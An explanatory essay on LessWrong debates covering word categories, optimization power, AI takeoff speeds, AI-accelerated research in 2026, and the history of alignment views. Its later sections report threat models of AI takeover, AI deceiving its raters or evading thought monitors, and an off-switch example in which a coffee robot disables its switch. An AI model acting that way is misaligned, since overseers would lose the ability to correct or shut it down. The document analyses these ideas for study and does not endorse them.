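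The formula can measure how much information is lost when a category boundary moves. Suppose people redefine "blegg" so that the word matches the metal 90% of the time instead of 98%, with everything else still evenly split. The word then carries 0.53 bits of information about the metal, down from 0.86. Davis can point to that loss of a third of a bit. Alexander can answer that kindness matters more, and Davis cannot refute that with information theory. The two disagreed less than their argument suggested. A commenter who defended Alexander on *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others* agreed that the choice of category isn't completely arbitrary, and said only that the best category for one purpose may be a poor one for another. Davis and Alexander disagree about whether sparing people distress is a legitimate purpose for a category.

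The argument about dolphins resumed in 2021, when Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued that "fish" naturally means all swimming creatures, as it does in the story of Jonah, regardless of ancestry. Davis answered in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* and returned to the subject in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, where he raised a good objection to his own view: since dolphins and fish do form a cluster, why should anyone except an evolutionary biologist care who is related to whom? One answer is that people have discovered more dimensions for comparing animals since Jonah's time. Dolphins resemble fish in shape and habitat, but their lungs, warm blood, milk and DNA group them with cows.

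Soares and Davis could have tabooed "fish" and still stated every fact about dolphins. But people can't taboo every word, because laws, official forms and ordinary conversation need shared words. Tabooing a word can get both sides to agree about the facts without settling whose definition to use.

### How much of this was new

Critics of LessWrong, many of them philosophy graduate students, have said that the sequence merely reinvents twentieth-century philosophy, and badly. Reason (2021) offered bounties for clear precedents, then examined the charge in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*.

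Thingspace is close to two earlier ideas. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) described family resemblance, in which things that share a name overlap in various ways but need not all have any one feature in common. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed prototype theory, which holds that people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others, as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Yudkowsky acknowledged some of his sources. He credited cognitive psychologists with the idea of categories that have a clear center and blurry edges, and according to *Reason* magazine he also cited the pragmatist philosophers Charles Peirce and William James.

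W. V. Quine is a worse fit, because he is best known for denying a sharp distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Yudkowsky relied on that distinction in *Disputing Definitions* when he argued that whatever is true by definition is true in every possible world, so you can't learn from it which world you live in. This puts Yudkowsky closer to the logical positivists whom Quine was attacking, although Reason thinks the comparison with them is based on a misreading.

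The philosopher David Chalmers published a method nearly identical to tabooing in 2011, three years after Yudkowsky, and Reason argues that if Yudkowsky was only repeating the pragmatists, so was Chalmers. But when Chalmers listed the contributions from LessWrong that he knew of, he named friendly AI and decision theory, not language.

Reason also interviewed Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher at the University of Illinois who had read the forum as a graduate student. He remembered it as "high-level amateur, low-level professional discourse in philosophy", with claims any academic would recognize. If he is right, the critics who call the sequence confused are wrong, and so are members who think academic philosophers missed all of its ideas. Livengood is only one friendly reader, and Reason admits that a proper search for precedents would take years.

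Livengood had one reservation that bears on Alexander and Davis. LessWrong members like to compare beliefs to a map and the world to its territory, but some things, such as money, exist only because people treat them as they do. In those cases, changing where a category's boundary lies can change the things being categorized.

A harsher reader dismissed the many-dimensional spaces as needless formalism and thought that invented terms like "thingspace" mainly cut LessWrong off from the professional literature. The criticism seems fair for thingspace, since Yudkowsky never calculates a distance in it. It is less fair for code lengths, which provide a definite test of whether a word is worth having. Most of the individual ideas are old. The sequence's own contribution was probably to connect them to information theory and turn them into habits that people could use during an argument.

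### "Intelligence" without the word

*Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book about AI, starts with a story from a panel held years earlier. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had argued that no machine could be intelligent, because it was just a machine. Yudkowsky lost patience and asked whether that would still be true of a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew off to Alpha Centauri. The chapter then tries to do without the word “intelligence”.

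It starts from 71 definitions of intelligence collected by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who summarized them as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, for example, but people can learn to build both. A gift of ten billion dollars would also help someone achieve more goals without making them smarter, so the definition must account for the resources used. This leads to Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization".

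This account of intelligence leaves out consciousness and understanding. That suited Yudkowsky's argument about the danger of AI, because he already thought of a mind as something that steers the future toward a small set of possible outcomes. Under this account, a critic who says that machines can't be intelligent must specify which results they can't bring about.

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure the steering in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the system prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

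optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

With eight equally likely outcomes, the score is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits for achieving the best one and −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits for achieving the second best. If only one outcome in 1,048,576 is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is 20 bits, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

This is the code-length formula again, so the score also measures how surprising the result would be if nothing had been steering toward it. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict any of the turns. A car that turned at random would almost never get there.

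### Where the measure fails

The score depends on which outcomes go on the list. Suppose a program's goal is to print the smallest whole number it can, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, the program scores about 33 bits. If it can handle twenty, the program scores about 66, although its output is the same.

The score also ignores difficulty. In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one member compared subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. If a random guess were equally likely to succeed at each, the two tasks would score the same. But a pocket calculator can subtract, while solving the formula can take a large computer longer than anyone is willing to wait.

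Another member objected that a mindless program that tries every possibility would get a perfect score if it had unlimited time. The reply was that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline, so a search that never finishes scores zero. This answers the objection, but it also means that a foolish king scores higher than a brilliant peasant, because the score measures power rather than intelligence.

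Other problems came up in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures. In one example, two buttons are equally easy to press, but the one that brings about the best possible world scores vastly more than the one that delivers a taco. It helps to weigh each outcome by how likely it was to happen anyway, since tacos are easier to come by in Berkeley than in a desert. But someone then has to work out those likelihoods, which the member who raised the problem thought was practically the whole task.

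The formula also uses only the order of preference. If the best of eight outcomes becomes a trillion times better, achieving it still scores 3 bits. The team behind the 2023 review looked for a measure that accounted for such differences and met six reasonable conditions. They proved that any such measure is expected utility, the average value of the results, on a suitable scale, so it would add little to what decision theorists already had.

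Yudkowsky had conceded at the start that nobody could calculate exact scores for most real problems, and he did not equate intelligence with a raw number of bits. Optimization power is a clear idea, but nobody can use it to rank two language models. People who argue about self-improving AI are therefore reasoning about the growth of a quantity they can't measure.

### Is it really AGI?

Tabooing words has been more useful than measuring. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, members tried to restate the distinction that Karnofsky had pressed on Yudkowsky's institute. One suggested that a tool keeps the choice of an answer separate from the choice of how to present it. But the more precisely this member described the difference, the less confident they became that nearly all powerful AIs of the near future would be tools, because each added detail was one more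 thing that had to be true. They might not have noticed this if they had kept using the word “tool”.

Yudkowsky had recommended the same treatment for the term "artificial intelligence" itself in 2008. He guessed that if some futurists were asked whether it would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate each other on agreeing. If they had to say what they expected to see without using the term, the agreement might disappear.

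Today's language models have made this a practical matter, because they resemble the blue egg with palladium inside. In people, certain abilities tend to come together. Someone who can write good software and explain a contract can usually also learn a new job over several months and notice when a project is going wrong. Models acquired some of these abilities well before others. "AGI" was a convenient name for the whole set when it was natural to expect a machine to acquire them together, but asking whether a model is AGI now combines several separate questions.

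Members who say that current models are already AGI tend to be comparing them with chess programs. One model can translate, write code and discuss medicine, so it is plainly general by that standard. Members who disagree tend to be asking whether a model could take over a person's job entirely, or run a research laboratory without help. Both groups can be right, because they mean different things by "AGI". Once they taboo the word, they can investigate which jobs a model can do, for how long and with how much supervision.

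An older test for narrow intelligence confuses how many intellectual tasks a machine can do with whether it has a body. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* uses IBM's Watson, which beat people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as an example of a narrow machine, because it would be helpless if someone dropped it in a lake or left it to find its own electricity. But Watson would fail in the lake partly because it has no body. A current language model would fail there too, however many intellectual tasks it can do.

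In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky described another source of confusion. People treat whatever is easy for them as requiring no intelligence, and they give a machine credit only for what it does beyond that. In 2008 he used this to explain why so many people thought AI had made no progress. This habit still affects arguments about AGI, since one mistake on a task any child can do may influence people more than many difficult tasks done well.

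Sometimes, though, people have to keep using the word. Nobody can score the forecast "AGI by 2035" until the forecaster says what would count as AGI, and a forecaster who settles the definition afterward can always claim to have been right.

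## The argument over how fast AI would improve

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about what would happen once a machine could do AI research. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself fast enough to take over the world within weeks or even hours, which he called going "foom". Hanson also expected AI to transform the economy quickly, but he thought many firms and countries would share the gains. MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as a free 730-page book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The two debated live in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to Dai and Crowley's LessWrong reference page of the same name, and Hanson wrote about the debate again in 2014.

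The answer matters for safety. If Yudkowsky was right, the first team to build such a machine might not get a second chance to fix a mistake in the machine's goals. On Hanson's view, people would see problems in weaker systems first, and no single machine would be strong enough to defeat everyone else.

### Hanson's case: growth spreads

Hanson started from economic history. By his rough estimates, the hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every thousand years, and the industrial economy about every fifteen. Growth therefore sped up about 250 times with the shift to farming and nearly 70 times with the shift to industry. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought machines that could replace human workers might cause such a jump, and his favored candidate was emulations, which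 are software copies of individual human brains.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander later described Hanson as expecting a gradual revolution in which many people build on each other's inventions, as they did from gears to steam engines to railroads. Alexander is right about who Hanson thought would do the inventing, but "gradual" understates the speed of Hanson's forecast, in which the economy doubles every few weeks.

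Hanson doubted that one project could keep such a jump to itself. Britain industrialized first, but its neighbors copied its machines or bought from it. A firm that made AI would still need chips, electricity, data and software, and specialized suppliers would make most of these better than it could. If it refused to trade, it would fall behind firms that traded. Hanson also expected AI systems to share tools and knowledge through common standards, so an improvement in one place would soon spread to others.

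Hanson tested the opposite view by imagining a company called UberTool. Its founders tell investors that each set of tools helps them design a better one, and that they will soon own much of the world economy. Most investors would laugh. Hanson pointed out that Douglas Engelbart, who developed the computer mouse, had tried something like this in the 1960s. Engelbart's tools were excellent, but his team did not take over any part of the economy.

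### Yudkowsky's case: a mind that improves its maker

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved Engelbart's brain, which designed each new tool and remained the slowest part of the process.

Yudkowsky argued that throughout history, whatever made the improvements had itself stayed roughly constant. Natural selection produced human brains, but those brains did not make natural selection work any better. People then invented writing, science and computers, yet a physicist in 2008 had much the same brain as a hunter 50,000 years earlier. He thought an AI that could redesign itself would be different, because each improvement would make it better at designing the next.

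Yudkowsky's main evidence that design matters was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are a few times larger and have a somewhat different structure, but only humans have gone to the moon. According to Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Hanson answered that this looked like a one-time gain from people becoming able to accumulate knowledge through culture. In Hanson's view, people's abilities come mostly from the knowledge they have collected, and an AI would have to acquire it piece by piece. The two therefore disagreed about how much a better architecture, the general design of a mind, can accomplish without that knowledge.

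Yudkowsky also argued that a process whose output feeds back into it should either taper off or grow explosively, because steady growth would require an unlikely balance between the two.

### The feedback equation

A simple equation makes that last claim precise. Let I be an AI's capability and t be time:

dI/dt = kI^a.

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent a measures how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. Dividing both sides by I gives the growth rate relative to size, kI^(a − 1). If a is below 1, this rate falls as I grows. If a equals 1, it stays at k, and capability grows exponentially: I = I₀e^(kt), where I₀ is the starting level. If a is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and I reaches infinity at the time

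t = I₀^(1 − a) ÷ ((a − 1)k).

Suppose capability starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year. The table shows how many years capability takes to reach 2, 4 and 8.

| a | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 36.6 | Each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | Each doubling takes 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 8.8 | Infinite at year 10 |

Yudkowsky was right that an exponent of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but he concluded too much from this. With a at 0.5, capability keeps growing roughly as the square of time rather than fizzling out. With a at 1.1, the tenth doubling still takes about 3.6 years, by which time capability has grown a thousandfold. Growth with an exponent near 1 can therefore look steady for decades.

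The equation also leaves out a lot. Real machines can't become infinitely capable, so the infinity only marks a point by which something must run out, such as electricity, chips or good ideas. The constant k lumps together everything else that goes into research. If a company triples its supply of chips, its models may improve faster even if AI contributes nothing to the work, so anyone who sees an acceleration has to find out what caused it. Experiments also take time, and even a thousand brilliant researchers may have to wait a month for a training run.

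The value of *a* also depends on how people measure capability. If *I* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so switching to the logarithm changes *a* from 1 to 0.

The equation's most serious limitation for this debate is that it has only one I. Hanson could accept a large exponent for the world economy and still deny that any single firm would have one. Representing his view would require a separate equation for each firm, with extra terms for what it buys from other firms, what it sells to them and what knowledge leaks to them.

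### What a Go program proved

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days it was better than any human. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. DeepMind had built a stronger program without using the knowledge of Go that players had developed over centuries. The design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of the two in earlier versions. And DeepMind had pulled ahead without a market of specialized suppliers.

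In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not expected this and would have lost money betting against the speed of the gains, "because reality held a more extreme position than I did". None of the programs had redesigned itself, so fast progress evidently didn't require the feedback loop at the center of his argument.

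Yudkowsky claimed on Facebook that progress in Go confirmed his predictions. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference to one product, but that most value comes from many small improvements. He said AlphaGo Zero was one capable system built mainly on one simple tool, which wasn't enough to show how complicated a broadly capable system has to be.

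Hanson's objection is strong. Go has fixed rules, so a computer can generate as much practice as it needs, but no company can simulate its customers that way. Yudkowsky had expected this objection. He granted that Go was a closed system, but asked Hanson's side to write down its new assumption and watch for evidence against it. The assumption was that the outside world contains vital facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly.

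### Slow takeoff is still fast

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano used economic growth to define a slow takeoff. World output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. The world economy normally grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history.

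He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. If AI is valuable, many companies will be trying to build it, and the slightly worse version will already be earning money and speeding up research. The extremely capable AI will then arrive in a world that AI has already changed. The comparison with chimpanzees did not persuade him, because natural selection had not favored skill with technology in chimpanzees, whereas AI companies work directly on the abilities they can sell.

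This definition doesn't rule out an explosive feedback loop. If world output followed the equation with a at 2, each doubling would take half as long as the one before. A four-year doubling would be followed by a two-year and then a one-year doubling, which is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test even though the curve is heading for infinity. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much warning people would get, though they could agree that AI would eventually improve itself extremely fast.

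### The scaling hypothesis

None of the three had built his case around language models. Gwern did in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from 2020, the year OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. Gwern argued that existing neural networks were simple and general enough to keep gaining new abilities if given more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), without new theories of intelligence.

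The argument depends on what it takes to predict text well. Researchers score a language model by its loss, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. This is the same formula used for code lengths. A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, or a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, now the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as models get more computation, by roughly a tenth for each tenfold increase.

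A language model can lower its loss a lot at first by learning which words are common and how grammar works. Gwern claimed that once a model has used up these easier patterns, it has to learn facts and reasoning to make the last small reductions in loss. For example, a model that can add will better predict the next words after "the train left at 2:40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at".

If so, a company could buy more capability by spending more. That fits neither side of the 2008 debate well. Hanson had expected AI to need a great deal of accumulated human knowledge, and language models do learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But a single network learned law, medicine and programming from that writing, without a separate supplier for each field. Yudkowsky had been right that a fairly simple design could be very general, but he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity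 it took and how quickly such systems improved with more computation.

Yudkowsky concluded that if companies could reach roughly human ability by scaling alone, AI might stay near that level for some time before any recursive self-improvement began, which fit poorly with his earlier view. Christiano had less to revise, since each new language model was somewhat better than the last and people found uses for the models long before they matched experts.

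### The 2021 exchange

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff at length in late 2021, in written conversations that MIRI published. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress wherever many people were investing in it. Yudkowsky thought it was easy to draw smooth curves afterward, once people knew which quantity to plot, and that these curves hid the jumps that mattered.

Much of the exchange was about what each view would have predicted. Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo should have surprised someone with Christiano's view, which frustrated Christiano, who disagreed. Go had attracted little money before DeepMind took it up, and a well-funded newcomer can easily beat a small field. They also discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned video games with much less practice than its predecessors. Yudkowsky asked whether a threefold, fivefold or tenfold jump in that kind of efficiency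 would count against Christiano's view, and complained that Christiano rarely named specific events that his view allowed or excluded.

The complaint was fair, but Yudkowsky's position was hard to test too. He was confident of an explosion only from an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician, and he was less sure the further below that level an AI was. His position therefore ruled out almost nothing that might happen earlier. Richard Ngo, another participant, objected more generally that Yudkowsky had twice inferred a sudden jump from one powerful abstraction, first recursive self-improvement and then the pursuit of goals, without allowing for how messy these would be in practice. The main thing Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on was a bet about when an AI would reach a certain standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

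### AI begins to do AI research

By 2026 people could try to measure the feedback loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, includes internal figures on its model, Claude. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, and in the second quarter a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated what the figure would mean if the quality of the code had stayed the same. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

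Other results in Anthropic's report are closer to research. The company regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI and asks them to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. However, the models do not choose the goal or the way to score it.

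The ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because the researcher had chosen poorly in every case, the test doesn't show that Claude's judgment is generally better than a researcher's, but the increase over about five months is evidence that it is improving.

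In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A different definition of "led" could give quite a different percentage, but only a strange definition would show no increase.

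METR then examined whether all this was making the models improve faster. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speedup. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

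In terms of the equation, METR was trying to separate I from k. The team measured progress partly with an index that combines many benchmarks and rises in a roughly straight line when computing power multiplies at a steady rate. If the line becomes twice as steep for reasons other than extra computation, the relative growth rate has gone up. An exponent above 1 would produce that change, but so could a single new research method. Epoch AI, a research group, found that its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, long before Claude was leading any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributed the acceleration mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

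Even so, many people had expected less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that METR's own team had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz did not find the result surprising and was surprised that so many others did.

### Who was right about what

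AI now speeds up the work that produces better AI, which is the central mechanism in Yudkowsky's argument. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Yudkowsky's emphasis on design over resources also looks better than it did when scaling was new. Kaplan wrote on December 4, 2026 that improved algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

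This qualifies the scaling hypothesis without refuting it. Gwern was right that a simple design could keep gaining abilities as it grew, but money spent on computation was not the main source of the latest gains. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong member Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a claim about "most" Claude models does not rule out that the strongest ones used more than 10²⁶ operations.

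The dependence on computation could weaken the loop. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026), a researcher at the think tank Forethought, considers methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. In one hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by only 1.1 times in a small run but by 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. Some of the progress credited to better software would then depend on having more chips, so an AI that improved its software without getting more chips would progress more slowly than past trends suggest. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure progress, but the data that would settle the question are not public.

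Hanson was right about how most of the progress happens. Anthropic gives a similar description, in which paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and, in between, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Several companies also remain close competitors, and none has left the rest of the world behind. He was less right about how much companies would share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Companies that can keep such insights secret have a better chance of pulling ahead than they would if tools were shared, as Hanson expected.

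Christiano can point to the long period in which AI has helped researchers without replacing them. The speedup still comes mainly from AI that assists people, according to Globaia's summary of the METR findings, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. This is much closer to Christiano's account than to one in which an AI suddenly redesigns itself.

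AI progress could still count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's economic test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. World output has not come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence did arrive that soon and output then doubled within a single year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, even if progress had looked gradual from inside the companies.

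## How views on alignment changed

The faster AI improves, the less time people will have to correct a machine with the wrong goals, so it matters a great deal how hard it is to give a machine the right ones. Yudkowsky has thought since the early 2000s that this is very hard. Some LessWrong members who had accepted his reasons began to doubt them when language models turned out to be good at working out what people want.

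### A wish and a burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are outside in a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, much like the device in his unfinished story. It uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until the outcome you specified occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you show it a photo of your mother and set it to favor futures in which she is far from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

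You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall out of a second-story window and break her neck. You wanted her alive, healthy and not traumatized, preferably without losing the family dog, and you didn't think to say so because a human rescuer wouldn't need to be told. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

How badly the wish goes depends on how hard the pump pushes. After all the resets, the chance of an outcome is proportional to

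(its ordinary chance) × (1 − its reset probability).

If the pump resets 99% of the time when a fair coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds are 99 to 1 for tails. Suppose a neighbor has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying your mother out, and the gas main has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If the pump resets 99% of rescues and no explosions, a rescue is still 10,000 times as likely as an explosion. If it resets all but one in a billion rescues, an explosion is 1,000 times as likely as a rescue. One reader raised a similar objection to the essay, which is correct for weak pumps, but Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to act like an extremely strong one.

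In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not discovery itself, would feel that it was making breakthroughs without making any. He later compared this to dialing nine of the ten digits of a phone number, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

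These examples give good reason to think that losing a whole value could be disastrous, but less reason to think the same of getting every value slightly wrong. People's values already differ, and if every small difference were fatal, putting one human in charge of the future would be nearly as dangerous as putting a machine in charge.

### MIRI's mathematics and Christiano's alternative

If nobody can write down everything people value, an AI has to learn those values, and people need to be able to correct the AI while it is still learning. MIRI's researchers tried to work out mathematically what kind of agent would let people correct it.

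One of their problems was that an AI that rewrites itself has to trust its successor's reasoning. But a theorem from the 1950s shows that no consistent system of arithmetic can prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. MIRI looked for a way around this using probabilities. In the 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed, Muehlhauser said "Paul" (Christiano) was developing this work, which had come out of a workshop the year before.

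An example illustrates the result. Let G be the sentence "the system gives G a probability below 1/2", and suppose the system always knows roughly what probabilities it assigns. If it gave G less than 1/2, it would know that G was true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gave G more than 1/2, it would know that G was false and should give it 0. Only a probability of exactly 1/2 avoids a contradiction. Even then, the system can know its own probability to any number of decimal places but can never be certain that it is exactly 1/2. A system can therefore have nearly complete knowledge of its own beliefs. This was an elegant result, but it was far from showing how to build a safe machine.

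Another problem was the off switch. Suppose a robot scores 10 points for bringing coffee and s points if someone turns it off, and there is a 30% chance that someone will. Its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × s if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch. The first exceeds the second by 0.3 × (s − 10). If s is below 10, the robot disables the switch. If s is above 10, it scores more by being turned off and may misbehave to make that happen. If s is exactly 10, both choices score the same, so it will break the switch if the switch is even slightly in its way. MIRI never found a formula that avoided all three problems.

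Christiano came to think that researchers should instead look for ways to align the kind of AI that companies were actually building, and that they could start by testing ideas on existing models. He reasoned that companies might reach AGI just by enlarging ordinary machine-learning systems, without understanding intelligence much better, and that an elegant theory of ideal agents might not describe those systems at all. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP.

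The basic technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. This rewards whatever looks good to the people comparing answers, who can be wrong or be tricked. Christiano hoped to avoid this by having AI help judge the answers, for instance by training models to find convincing objections to each other's proposals.

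### "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". Readers asked whether it was an April Fools' joke, but his pessimism was real. He no longer expected humanity to survive, and suggested that people measure their work by how much it improved the log odds of survival, log₂(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance of surviving. Going from a 0.1% chance to 0.2% adds about one bit, as much as going from 50% to 67%. By this measure, people who thought the odds were terrible could still do worthwhile work without pretending otherwise.

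Two months later, Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of more than forty points. He would count it as success if an AGI could carry out one enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could try again after every failure, but he expected the first serious failure to kill everyone.

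Because powerful chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after one company could destroy the world, five others could too. A company that built a weak, safe AI would do nothing to stop them, so he argued that somebody would have to use a powerful AI for what he called a pivotal act, one that prevents anyone else from building a deadly AI. His example was destroying every graphics processor in the world, though he said he didn't advocate that.

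An AI capable of such an act could also kill everyone, so its developers can't train it by letting it act dangerously and correcting it afterward. They have to train it in safe conditions, and Yudkowsky thought the good behavior it learned there wouldn't carry over to dangerous ones. He gave the example of natural selection, which shaped people entirely by how many descendants they left, yet people invented contraception once they were clever enough. He also argued that training corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but may not correct a wrong goal, because an AI with one can still behave well on every training task. He therefore expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behavior.

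Yudkowsky also thought nobody could check whether an AI was aligned. He argued that an AI could win approval by deceiving its raters, and that nobody could spot a plan to kill them in the billions of numbers inside a network. Training an AI to avoid setting off a detector for bad thoughts would, in his view, partly train it to have bad thoughts that were harder to detect.

Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) and agreed with more of this than people who call him an optimist might expect. He thought AI might well take power from humanity deliberately and permanently, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that no current plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. He also agreed about maximizing log odds. Because companies could make valuable products without solving alignment, he thought ordinary commercial failures wouldn't force them to solve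 it.

But Christiano thought Yudkowsky kept confusing two claims. Even if developers must succeed on the first critical try, they may still learn from earlier tries. They can study deception, for example, in systems too weak to do much harm. Yudkowsky had argued that deception would hide any problems that came after it. Christiano answered that people are doomed anyway if they fail to solve deception, and can study the other problems once they solve it.

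Christiano also denied that training involves a single jump from safe to dangerous conditions, because developers can keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection. People bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thought, would probably show both traits across the present range of human behavior, though this might fail far beyond it. He expected weaker AIs to speed up alignment research before any AI could take over the world. People would only need to check the AIs' ideas, which is usually much easier than coming up with them.

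Christiano gave little weight to MIRI's failure to solve the off-switch problem, because a small group had failed at one problem and society had hardly tried. That judgment seems right, but his list has weaknesses too. He described his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", and his breeding example leaves room for Yudkowsky's worry, which is about systems far outside the range that breeders can test. A LessWrong member who later reviewed the post wrote that most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano where the two men disagreed.

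### The optimists' case

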